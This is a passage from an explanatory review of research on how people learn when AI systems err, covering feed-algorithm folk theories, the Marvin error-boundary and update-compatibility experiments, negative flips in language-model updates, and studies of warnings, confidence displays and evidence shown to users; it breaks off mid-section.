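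Most people who failed never found the right idea. Of the roughly 1,000 people who saw an algorithm that broke at least one condition, only 8 described it completely or almost completely. Those who worked out an algorithm completely got 97.5% of their predictions right. People who were stuck tended to fall back on familiar explanations. For example, 44% of those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar counts thought it used them. Eslami and colleagues had heard similar theories about Facebook a decade earlier.

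The experiment gives good evidence that a complex algorithm can be predictable, but weaker evidence that these three conditions are exactly the right ones. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met each condition, and they describe some of the algorithms that failed as contrived. The third condition is also almost true by definition, because if people and an algorithm apply the same idea with the same results, people who know the idea will predict the algorithm correctly. Where the researchers added random errors, even someone who understood the ranking perfectly would have got some predictions wrong.

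None of the 25 algorithms adapted to the user the way real feeds do. Popowski and colleagues expect many real feeds to fail the second condition, because these feeds combine many unrelated signals. But they suggest that a personal feed might still be predictable if "it picks what I like" describes it well enough. They haven't tested either idea.

### Can a false belief be good enough?

Whether a folk theory is true may not matter as long as it helps a person get what they want from a feed. Some participants in Popowski and colleagues' experiment did very well with false theories. One put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Many people who saw a ranking by likes thought that it also used replies, retweets or views. This mistake didn't reduce their accuracy, because all four counts gave the same order in that set of posts.

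But only 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm, and people whose theories were completely wrong averaged 55%, barely better than guessing. A false theory also works only as long as the coincidence behind it lasts. For example, a person who thinks replies decide the ranking will misjudge the rank of a post with hundreds of angry replies and few likes.

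A false theory can also stop people from using a control that works. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees pressed "Not interested" less often because the app kept recommending loosely related posts. On TikTok, at least, continuing to press it would probably have worked. Other theories are too vague to be wrong. Someone who believes that a platform shows people whatever it wants them to see can explain any feed after the fact, but can't use the theory to change their feed.

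How accurate a person's theory has to be depends on what they want to do. Someone who browses for fun may only need to know that a feed favours popular posts and hides offensive ones. Someone who posts about recovering from self-harm needs to know much more precisely what the software treats as inappropriate, because it may hide a post that could help others. Popowski and colleagues note that their experiment measured only whether people could predict an algorithm's usual behaviour, and that recognising its mistakes may take a different kind of knowledge.

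## The Marvin experiments: learning when an AI adviser is wrong, and losing that knowledge after an update

Knowing when an AI is wrong matters more when it gives advice than when it selects posts for a feed, because the person has to decide each time whether to follow the advice. Two companion papers by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this knowledge with a game in which players could earn money only by learning when an AI called Marvin was wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* studied which patterns of error people can learn, and *Updates in Human-AI Teams* examined what happens to that knowledge when a new version of the AI makes different errors.

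### How the game worked

Players, hired through the online job site Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw objects pass along a factory line and had to decide whether each one was defective. Marvin recommended an answer. The player could accept it or press a "compute" button, which overrode Marvin and supplied the right answer. The game then showed the result at once and paid the player:

| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
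|---|---|---|
| **Player accepts** | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| **Player overrides** | 0 | 0 |

The large penalty imitates work such as medicine, where a wrong decision can do far more harm than a right one does good. The objects differed in features such as shape, size and colour, and the researchers chose at random which combinations counted as defective so that players would not learn to spot defects themselves. Players could score well only by working out where Marvin went wrong.

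If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents, or 20*p* − 16, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Suppose Marvin is right on 80 objects out of 100. A player who always accepts gains 320 cents on those 80 and loses 320 on the other 20, and so earns nothing, as does a player who always overrides. But a player who knows exactly which answers are wrong overrides those 20, accepts the other 80 and earns 320 cents, or 3.2 cents an object.

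A player who only partly understands when Marvin fails earns something in between. Suppose Marvin makes 20 errors in 100 objects, all on small circles, half of them red and half blue. A player who has noticed only the red ones still accepts ten wrong answers and earns an average of 1.6 cents an object. Another player distrusts Marvin on everything small, including 20 small squares that it gets right, and earns 2.4 cents. Being too suspicious costs less here because a needless override forgoes 4 cents, while accepting a wrong answer loses 16.

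Bansal and colleagues followed one player who had to learn this rule. The player first learned to override Marvin on small red circles and then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to override those too, the player made a mistake on another small red circle, and only then seems to have realised that colour didn't matter. Most of the player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

### What an error boundary is

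Marvin is a model, *h*, that takes an object, *x*, and gives an answer, *h*(*x*). Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function, *f*, that takes the object and the answer and returns "true" if the answer is right and "false" if it is wrong. This differs from the model's decision boundary, which separates the objects Marvin labels defective from those it labels sound.

The player's mental model, *m*, is also a function. It takes the features the player can see and returns "true" if the player trusts Marvin on such an object. The player does well when *m* matches *f*. A perfect match may be impossible if the person and the AI have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed medicine, while the AI has only the patient's electronic records.

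An error boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. The researchers wrote each rule as one or more alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold. The rule "small and circle" has one alternative with two conditions. If a medical AI fails on old patients with high blood pressure and on young patients with low blood pressure, its rule has two alternatives with two conditions each, so its error boundary is less parsimonious.

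An error boundary is stochastic, or partly random, if no rule of this kind separates all the errors from all the correct answers. An AI that always fails on small circles and never on anything else has a non-stochastic boundary. If it gets one in ten small circles right, the boundary is slightly stochastic.

The researchers give three reasons for such randomness. A model may get some unusual cases wrong because handling them would complicate its general method. The outcome it predicts may be partly unpredictable. Or the person may not see the feature that the errors depend on. For example, if Marvin failed on every object heavier than a kilogram and the game did not display weights, the errors would look random to a player, though an engineer could describe them exactly.

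### Which errors players could learn

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which left about 19. This also removed anyone who tried and failed, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was. With groups this small, modest differences between versions could be due to chance.

On average, the remaining players' earnings moved closer over time to those of someone who knew the error boundary perfectly. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, a doctoral dissertation that includes both studies, Bansal (2021) adds that the gap shrank to zero for most players. Marvin's players did better than AuPair's listeners, who did not learn how the recommender worked by using it. But Marvin's players got a clear verdict after every decision, and they only had to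 learn where the AI failed, not how it worked.

Players earned less when Marvin erred on two kinds of object instead of one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules. To prevent an eye-catching feature from distorting the comparison, the researchers gave different players rules of the same form, such as "red and square" for one and "blue and circle" for another.

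When the rule had a single alternative, players did better if it had more conditions, even though the researchers' definition counts such a rule as less parsimonious. This complicates the advice to keep the rule short. Bansal and colleagues explain that extra conditions make the errors more specific. Someone who has to avoid only small red circles can safely accept Marvin's answer on nearly everything else. So the difficulty for players seems to have been remembering several separate kinds of failure.

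The researchers then added randomness. In three versions of the game, Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule. In a fourth, it also made some errors on objects that did not. The payoffs show how much a player who knew the rule would gain or lose on average by accepting:

| Chance of error if the object fits the rule | Chance of error if it doesn't | Average result of accepting if it fits | Average result of accepting if it doesn't |
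|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every row, the best strategy is to override Marvin on objects that fit the rule and accept its answer on all others. In the first three versions, the share of players who chose the best action rose over time and reached 100%. In the fourth, where Marvin made errors both on objects that fit the rule and on objects that didn't, the share stayed close to 50%.

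Even one-sided randomness caused some trouble. When Marvin was wrong on only 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, there were more rounds in which it was right but fewer than half of the players trusted it. Some of this distrust was justified, because overriding Marvin was still the better bet when an object fitted the rule, even if Marvin turned out to be right.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that two-sided errors make the boundary hard to learn, which is plausible because a player who loses 16 cents on a large square can't tell whether the rule is wrong or Marvin failed at random. But the payoffs offer a second explanation. In the fourth version, accepting an answer outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent, with a 15% chance of losing 16 cents, so a player who gave up and overrode everything lost very little. The experiment doesn't separate players who couldn't learn the rule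 from players who had little reason to use it.

The researchers advise developers to consider how easily users can learn an AI's errors, as well as how many it makes, and sometimes to accept slightly lower accuracy for errors that are easier to learn. The game's payoffs suggest how much accuracy might be worth giving up. If Marvin is 80% accurate and its errors follow a simple rule, a player who knows the rule earns an average of 3.2 cents an object. If its errors were completely random, the player could do no better than accept every recommendation, and Marvin would have to be 96% accurate for the player to earn the same amount. The advantage of predictable errors would shrink if the penalty for errors were smaller.

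### How a more accurate Marvin can lower a player's earnings

Once players have learned an error boundary, the developer may release a new version with a different one. Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the new version is right on every input that the old version got right. Formally, *h*₁(*x*) = *y* must imply *h*₂(*x*) = *y* for every input *x*, where *h*₁ is the old version, *h*₂ is the new one and *y* is the right answer.

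Few updates meet that standard completely, so the researchers also define a compatibility score, which is the number of inputs that both versions get right divided by the number that the old version got right. A score of 1 means the update is fully compatible, and a score of 0 means the new version fails on everything the old one got right.

Suppose a player has learned that the old Marvin fails on small circles, which are 20 objects out of 100. The developer replaces it with an 85% accurate version that gets all the small circles right but fails on 15 large red squares that the old one got right. If the player doesn't notice the change, they still override Marvin on the 20 small circles and earn nothing on them. They accept its answers on the other 80 objects, gaining 260 cents from the 65 right answers and losing 240 cents on the 15 wrong ones. They earn 20 cents in total, or 0.2 cents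 an object, down from 3.2 with the old Marvin.

The compatibility score is 65/80, or about 0.81. The following table compares this update with a compatible one, in which the new Marvin's 15 errors are all on small circles:

| What the player does | Old Marvin (80% accurate) | New Marvin with different errors (85%) | New Marvin with no new errors (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent |
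| Overrides on small circles | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Knows exactly where the current version fails | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

After the incompatible update, the player who had studied the old Marvin earns less than someone who always accepts. The compatible update does no harm even if the player never hears about it, but the player has to learn which small circles are now safe before earning the extra 0.2 cents.

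A score of 0.81 is the lowest possible for an update from 80% to 85% accuracy, though it may sound high. Even if the new version corrects all 20 old errors, it needs another 65 right answers to reach 85, and those must come from the 80 objects that the old version got right. A company that reports a high compatibility score for two accurate models may therefore be telling its customers very little, unless it also reports the lowest possible score.

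The researchers ran this comparison with real players, who worked with one version of Marvin and then with a more accurate one. According to Bansal's summary, compatible updates improved the combined performance of player and AI, while incompatible updates reduced it even though the AI itself had improved. An A/B test that measured only Marvin's accuracy would have shown both kinds of update to be improvements.

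The loss need not be permanent, because players saw the result of every decision and would learn from a few 16-cent penalties on large red squares that something had changed. How much harm an update does in practice depends on how quickly people notice the change and learn the new pattern, and on how often the developer changes the pattern again.

### Training an update to avoid new errors

Bansal and colleagues also examined updates to real classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on three tasks where errors have serious consequences. They found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. In the worst case, the compatibility score was 0.40, meaning that the new version failed on 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

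If the new version gets at least as many cases right as the old one, a score of 0.40 is possible only when the old version was fairly weak, with at most 62.5% of cases right. Its users would already have had many errors to remember.

The researchers' remedy is to change what the new model is trained to do. Training normally reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, where *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *p* is the probability that the new model gives to yes, the usual log loss is

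*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

(The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Taken literally, that version would train the model to give wrong answers.)

The new training objective is *L* + λ*D*. The penalty *D* equals *L* if the old model got the example right, and zero if it got it wrong. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much compatibility matters. Suppose the right answer is yes and the new model gives it a probability of 0.6, for a loss *L* of about 0.51. With λ = 2, the loss counts three times on every example the old model got right, so the total here is 1.53 if the old model was right and 0.51 if it was wrong.

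This extra weight can cause the update to fix fewer of the old model's errors. By raising λ, the researchers could get more compatibility with some loss of performance. According to Bansal, the first gains in compatibility generally required little loss, and later ones required more. A developer could therefore avoid many new errors without giving up much of the improvement.

The compatibility score weights all new errors equally, but an error does more damage in cases where a user has learned to trust the AI. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the update to each user. It reports a better balance of accuracy and compatibility on average, but the benefit varied widely between users. The method also assumes that the developer can maintain different models for different users, which is easier with a small classifier than with a large chatbot.

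### How far the game resembles real use

Marvin's players could judge an answer only by remembering when Marvin had been wrong before, but people who use AI at work can often look at the case themselves. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied novices learning to diagnose cancer with an AI's help. In their first 15 cases, their diagnoses diverged from the AI's far more when the AI was wrong (0.756 on the study's measure) than when it was right (0.138). They were evaluating the AI's answers, so they could catch errors that followed no pattern.

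Users can also find signs of an error in the answer itself. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, 2026), people got better with practice at understanding how a translation system performed, mainly by noticing surface signs of error, and especially if they knew some of the original language. An incompatible update should harm such users less than it harmed Marvin's players, as long as the new errors are still visible. A new version that makes the same number of errors in more fluent language could be worse for them, and a compatibility score would not reveal this.

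The game also gave people an unusual amount of feedback. A doctor may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, and a chatbot's user may never find out. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes work by Lu and Yin, who found that when people get little feedback on an AI's performance, they fall back on rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on it too much or too little.

Delayed feedback makes it harder to work out which decision caused a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports that people blamed the wrong decisions under these conditions. However, it judged them against the choices of an AI that had trained without a human partner, and it acknowledges that this may not be the right standard. Some people it counted as biased may have had good reasons to depart from the AI's plan.

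People who rarely find out whether an AI's answers were right will take longer to notice that its errors have moved after an update. But they may never have learned the old error boundary, in which case they have no such knowledge to lose. The 2019 result applies best to people who use one system for a long time and regularly see how its answers turn out, such as a radiologist who follows up patients. A developer could also help users learn faster by telling them where the AI fails, which Marvin's makers deliberately did not do.

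### Do people care which tasks an AI gets wrong?

Marvin made simple recommendations, whereas recent AI writes documents, draws pictures and produces code. Recent AI can also fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 adults in the United States react to this pattern, using an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

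Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then wrote their own instructions for new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded. The game drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the attempt is worth.

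The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams (an average of 23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on hard ones (25 cents; p = .161). The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because they are more surprising.

The bids also varied little with the error rate. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, an attempt would have been worth 45 cents to those who saw one failure in ten and 25 cents to those who saw five in ten. The bids fell by only 6 cents, not 20. By this standard, people who had seen the most reliable tool undervalued it the most. Some of their caution may have been sensible, since success now depended on their own instructions rather than someone else's.

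These average bids measure how much people relied on the tool, but not whether they relied on it for the right diagrams. Someone who had learned that it failed on simple diagrams should have bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, but could have had the same average as someone who had learned nothing and bid a middling amount for everything. Participants also didn't see their results until the end, so they couldn't refine their beliefs as Marvin's players did.

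Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI with strange abilities as long as its errors are predictable. People readily use calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, because they know what calculators can do. The researchers propose that later experiments vary how easily people can learn the error pattern, as Bansal and colleagues did with Marvin. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a paper on mental models, notes that little research has compared different patterns of error. It is uncertain whether the Marvin results hold for AI that generates text or pictures, especially since a chatbot's errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "small circles".

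### Updates to language models

Researchers have applied the idea of compatibility to language models, usually by counting negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the share of the old version's right answers that flipped, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. They tested fairly small models released between 2023 and 2025 that anyone can download.

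The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points:

| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy | GSM8K: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
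| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

Accuracy scores alone are a poor measure of how much an update changed. Llama 3.1 scored almost the same as Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro, but it missed 277 of the 951 questions Llama 3 had answered correctly and correctly answered about 259 that Llama 3 had missed. On GSM8K, Mistral's update greatly improved accuracy, but the new version still missed almost a quarter of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

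Not every flip would have upset a user's mental model. The models had to answer the MMLU-Pro questions without writing out their reasoning, and none of the old versions got more than 42% right. Some of their right answers were probably lucky guesses that the next version didn't repeat. Consistent with this, the flips on MMLU-Pro were concentrated among questions on which the old model had been unsure. A user could hardly have learned to rely on those answers. The link between flips and uncertainty was weaker in maths and weaker still in programming, so luck is a less convincing explanation there.

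Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that a new version should also stay consistent with the old one when both are wrong. People develop ways of coping with an AI's habitual mistakes. For example, someone may know that a model always leaves the last speaker out of a meeting summary, and add that speaker's part by hand. If the next version leaves out the first speaker instead, the number of errors is the same, but the user's routine no longer catches them. The 2019 compatibility score ignores such changes because it counts only cases the old version got right.

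Echterhoff and colleagues reduced negative flips with a small set of additional weights trained on top of the new model. Training pulls the combined model towards the new version's behaviour on words it predicts correctly, and towards the old version's on words it gets wrong. This cut the rate of negative flips by up to 40% when Meta's Llama 1 gave way to Llama 2, so most of the flips remained even in the best case. The problem is also unsolved for simpler classifiers, where *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting the categories a model already knows may leave it worse at learning new ones.

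Another approach is to keep the old model running and send it the requests on which the new one seems most likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this with a tenth of the requests. In one programming test, it recovered 5 of 17 lost answers and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other tests, it brought no clear gain, because the old model also failed on requests that the new one would have got right. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update, and the researchers chose among them after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose in advance.

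None of these studies of language models involved users, so they show that answers change but not how much the changes harmed anyone. Evidence from real use is more anecdotal. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users found that their usual ways of writing prompts no longer worked as well. Those users lost practical knowledge of how to get good answers, which is broader than knowledge of an error boundary. The new model could be better on average and still be worse for them.

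People can relearn an AI's weaknesses only if they know it has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. A programmer who had learned how one version behaved could suddenly lose the benefit of that knowledge when the company replaced it.

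Software developers can partly protect themselves by requesting a version that won't change, where the company offers one, and rerunning their own tests before moving to the next, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises. People who use a chatbot through its app usually can't do either. They may not become more careful after a bad update, since earlier research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse.

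## Telling people where an AI fails: experiments with failure descriptions and training

Marvin's players had to lose money to find out where it failed. A developer who already knows a system's weak points could simply tell people about them. Whether this helps needs testing, because researchers have tried other information that seemed just as useful, such as explanations of an AI's answers, and much of it did not help people catch mistakes.

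### Why people with an AI often do worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

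The table gives the size of each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| People with an AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
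| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks such as writing | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

About 85% of the results came from tasks with fixed options, such as deciding whether a hotel review is fake. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product.

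Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. An explanation here means a reason for a single answer, such as the words that led an AI to call a review fake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports, from its survey of earlier research, that explanations tend to make people accept more of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. An explanation usually describes how the AI reached its answer without giving the person a way to check it, and a plausible reason for a wrong answer can be as persuasive as one for a right answer. Making people think harder before they accept advice can reduce overreliance, but it takes more effort.

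Explanations may work better when people find out whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same experiments and found that a typical one had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback. People who got explanations without feedback did clearly worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). They tended to do better when they got both (*g* = 0.30), although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

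Only 24 of the 370 results involved both explanations and feedback, and no experiment compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The pattern held when the researchers allowed for several such differences one at a time, but it still needs a direct test.

### Warnings about groups of cases

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) proposed giving users behaviour descriptions, short statements of how well an AI does on a specific kind of input. A spam filter might come with a note that it wrongly flags about half of all marketing emails. A behaviour description gives a pattern across many answers, unlike an explanation, which gives the reason for one.

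To test the idea, they hired 225 online workers to label 30 items each in one of three tasks. In every task, the AI did badly on two groups of items:

| Task | Items the AI often got wrong |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a hotel review is genuine or fake | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Choose which of ten kinds of scene a satellite image shows | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses |
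| Choose which of ten species a bird belongs to | Cactus wrens and house wrens; red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, with the AI's answers, or with both the answers and warnings. The warnings appeared on the ten items from the weak groups. In the review task, the researchers warned people that the AI was 20% or 40% accurate for that type of review. In the other two tasks, they told people how often the AI confused the two categories.

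The AI was a mock-up, which let the researchers fix its errors in advance. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. That comes to 22 out of 30, or 73%, although the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues give average accuracies for reviews and birds:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and warnings |
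|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant difference from people alone |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On reviews and birds, people who had the AI's answers with warnings did significantly better than people working alone. They beat both the AI and people working alone only on birds. People who had the AI's answers without warnings did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from either other group in any task. The experiment therefore shows that people can do better with an AI and warnings than with no AI, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the warnings.

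The clearest evidence that the warnings helped comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on them than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also got warnings did about as well as people working alone, so the warnings seem to have prevented that loss.

Cabrera and colleagues also describe an unexpected benefit. People who got warnings seemed to follow the AI more often on the 20 ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. If a system labels its weak spots, a user can reasonably take the absence of a label as a good sign. The evidence for this benefit is weaker. Judging from the paper's confidence intervals, people with warnings were about 7 percentage points more accurate on ordinary reviews than people who had the AI alone, but the difference was not significant. On ordinary satellite images, the gap was about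 1 point.

The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on short reviews or on those with many exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the other ten would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. People with warnings averaged 69%, less than the AI alone. They might have done better if the warning had told them to choose the opposite answer.

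People had little to gain on satellite images, since they were already right about 90% of the time when working alone and could see most of the AI's errors for themselves.

People with warnings also improved by about 0.6 percentage points per item on reviews and 0.3 on birds. In the review task, they started at about the same level as people without warnings and only gradually learned to use the warnings.

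Afterwards, people rated how helpful the AI was, how likely they were to use it again and how much they trusted it. The warnings made no significant difference to any of these ratings, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. A company that only surveyed its users would have missed the change in people's decisions on the woodpecker task.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often such warnings would matter, because a third of its items came from the weak groups. If an AI with the same accuracy on each kind of item really were 90% accurate overall, only about 8% of items would need a warning. The participants also weren't experts and earned no bonus for right answers, so a radiologist might use the same information quite differently.

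### How to write a warning, and why not fix the fault

Cabrera and colleagues wrote their descriptions according to three rules:

- A description should be actionable, so that the user knows both whether to override the AI and what to do instead. The woodpecker warning did this by naming the two species that the AI confused.
- It should be simple. This rule comes partly from the Marvin experiments and partly from research in which too much detail about a model made people worse at noticing its errors.
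- It should be significant, meaning that it concerns a common failure or one with serious consequences. People who see too many alerts start to ignore them.

These rules can conflict. A rare failure that could kill a patient deserves a warning, but a doctor may already be ignoring the warnings about common failures.

Developers may need to tell users about a fault because fixing it can be difficult. Cabrera and colleagues argue that nobody can edit a neural network the way a programmer corrects a line of code. Developers interviewed in earlier research said that fixing one problem often caused others, and some avoided updates for that reason. A fix may also need new training data that are expensive to collect, such as recordings of uncommon accents.

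They present descriptions as a way for people to work with an imperfect system while its developers try to improve it. Developers can also release a new description with an update, so that users don't have to relearn the AI's weaknesses by trial and error. But developers then have to keep descriptions current, because an old one can mislead people after an update. If a new version can identify red-headed woodpeckers, an old warning that the AI gets them wrong will lead people to override correct answers.

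Someone also has to find the groups on which the AI performs poorly. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that users could report failures and vote on them, much as online workers did when they described a model's mistakes for the Deblinder tool.

### Overall accuracy, confidence and accuracy on similar cases

Many products give users some measure of how reliable the AI is. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 Americans judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours. One group had no AI, and the other four saw an AI's answers, with different information about its reliability. Everyone had ten practice cases and learned after each decision whether they were right.

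The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases, so a person who always followed it would have scored 80%. The groups averaged:

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

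Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them more willing to follow it but didn't significantly improve their scores. It gave them a reason to rely more on the AI in general, but not on any particular answer.

The AI was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, and its confidence came from the average of the trees' estimates. To describe the forest's strengths and weaknesses, Behzad and colleagues trained another decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right. This tree sorted people into groups by their details. For each new person, the software reported how often the forest had been right about others in the same group, for example 82.5% of the time. The figure is like a behaviour description that doesn't name the group, since the user learns how well the AI does on "similar individuals" but not what makes them similar.

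People who saw the AI's confidence and people who saw its accuracy for similar people both scored significantly higher than people who had no AI. They scored 3.5 and 2.5 points higher, respectively, than people who saw only the AI's answer.

Seeing the AI's confidence, or its accuracy for similar people, made people less likely to follow its wrong answers when the figure was low and more likely when it was high. The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight wrong answers came with a low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. The odds that people followed a wrong answer were 39% lower with a low confidence figure, and 45% lower with a low accuracy figure, than when they saw the answer alone. The odds were 2.8 times as high with a high confidence figure and 1.9 times as high with a high accuracy figure.

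A confidence display therefore helps only to the extent that the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing accuracy for similar people was slightly better at helping users decide when to trust the AI, but the two displays did not differ significantly. Neither display made people feel they understood the AI better.

### Evidence without the AI's verdict

A low confidence score doesn't always stop people from following an AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI that checks facts by searching the web. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an average person.

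The researchers first tried accepting the AI's verdict only when its confidence was above 62% and giving the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This approach raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same full set, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

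The researchers then tested several ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict relied on the AI too much. They did better than people without help when the AI was right, and significantly worse when it was wrong. Also showing them the confidence score did not prevent this, even though the score was low for every sentence.

Showing people search results and quotations worked better without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. A person reading quotations has to decide whether they support the sentence, and can do so even if the AI misread them. In a further round, majority votes by people who saw the evidence raised accuracy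 on the full set to 91.3%.

By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made it significantly worse. A company that tested its design only on beginners would not have found these effects.

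### Breaking advice into parts

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as a patient's scans and blood tests, into a single recommendation. Also showing people a separate recommendation based on each kind of data might help them spot errors, especially when those recommendations disagree. Mishra and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 240 people who judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave one answer based on the photographs, another based on the specifications, and an overall answer based on both.

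Each person judged 16 cars. The researchers chose them so that the overall answer was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two parts agreed. Some people saw only the overall answer, while others also saw the two parts. Half of each group got explanations as well. The results below average over people with and without explanations:

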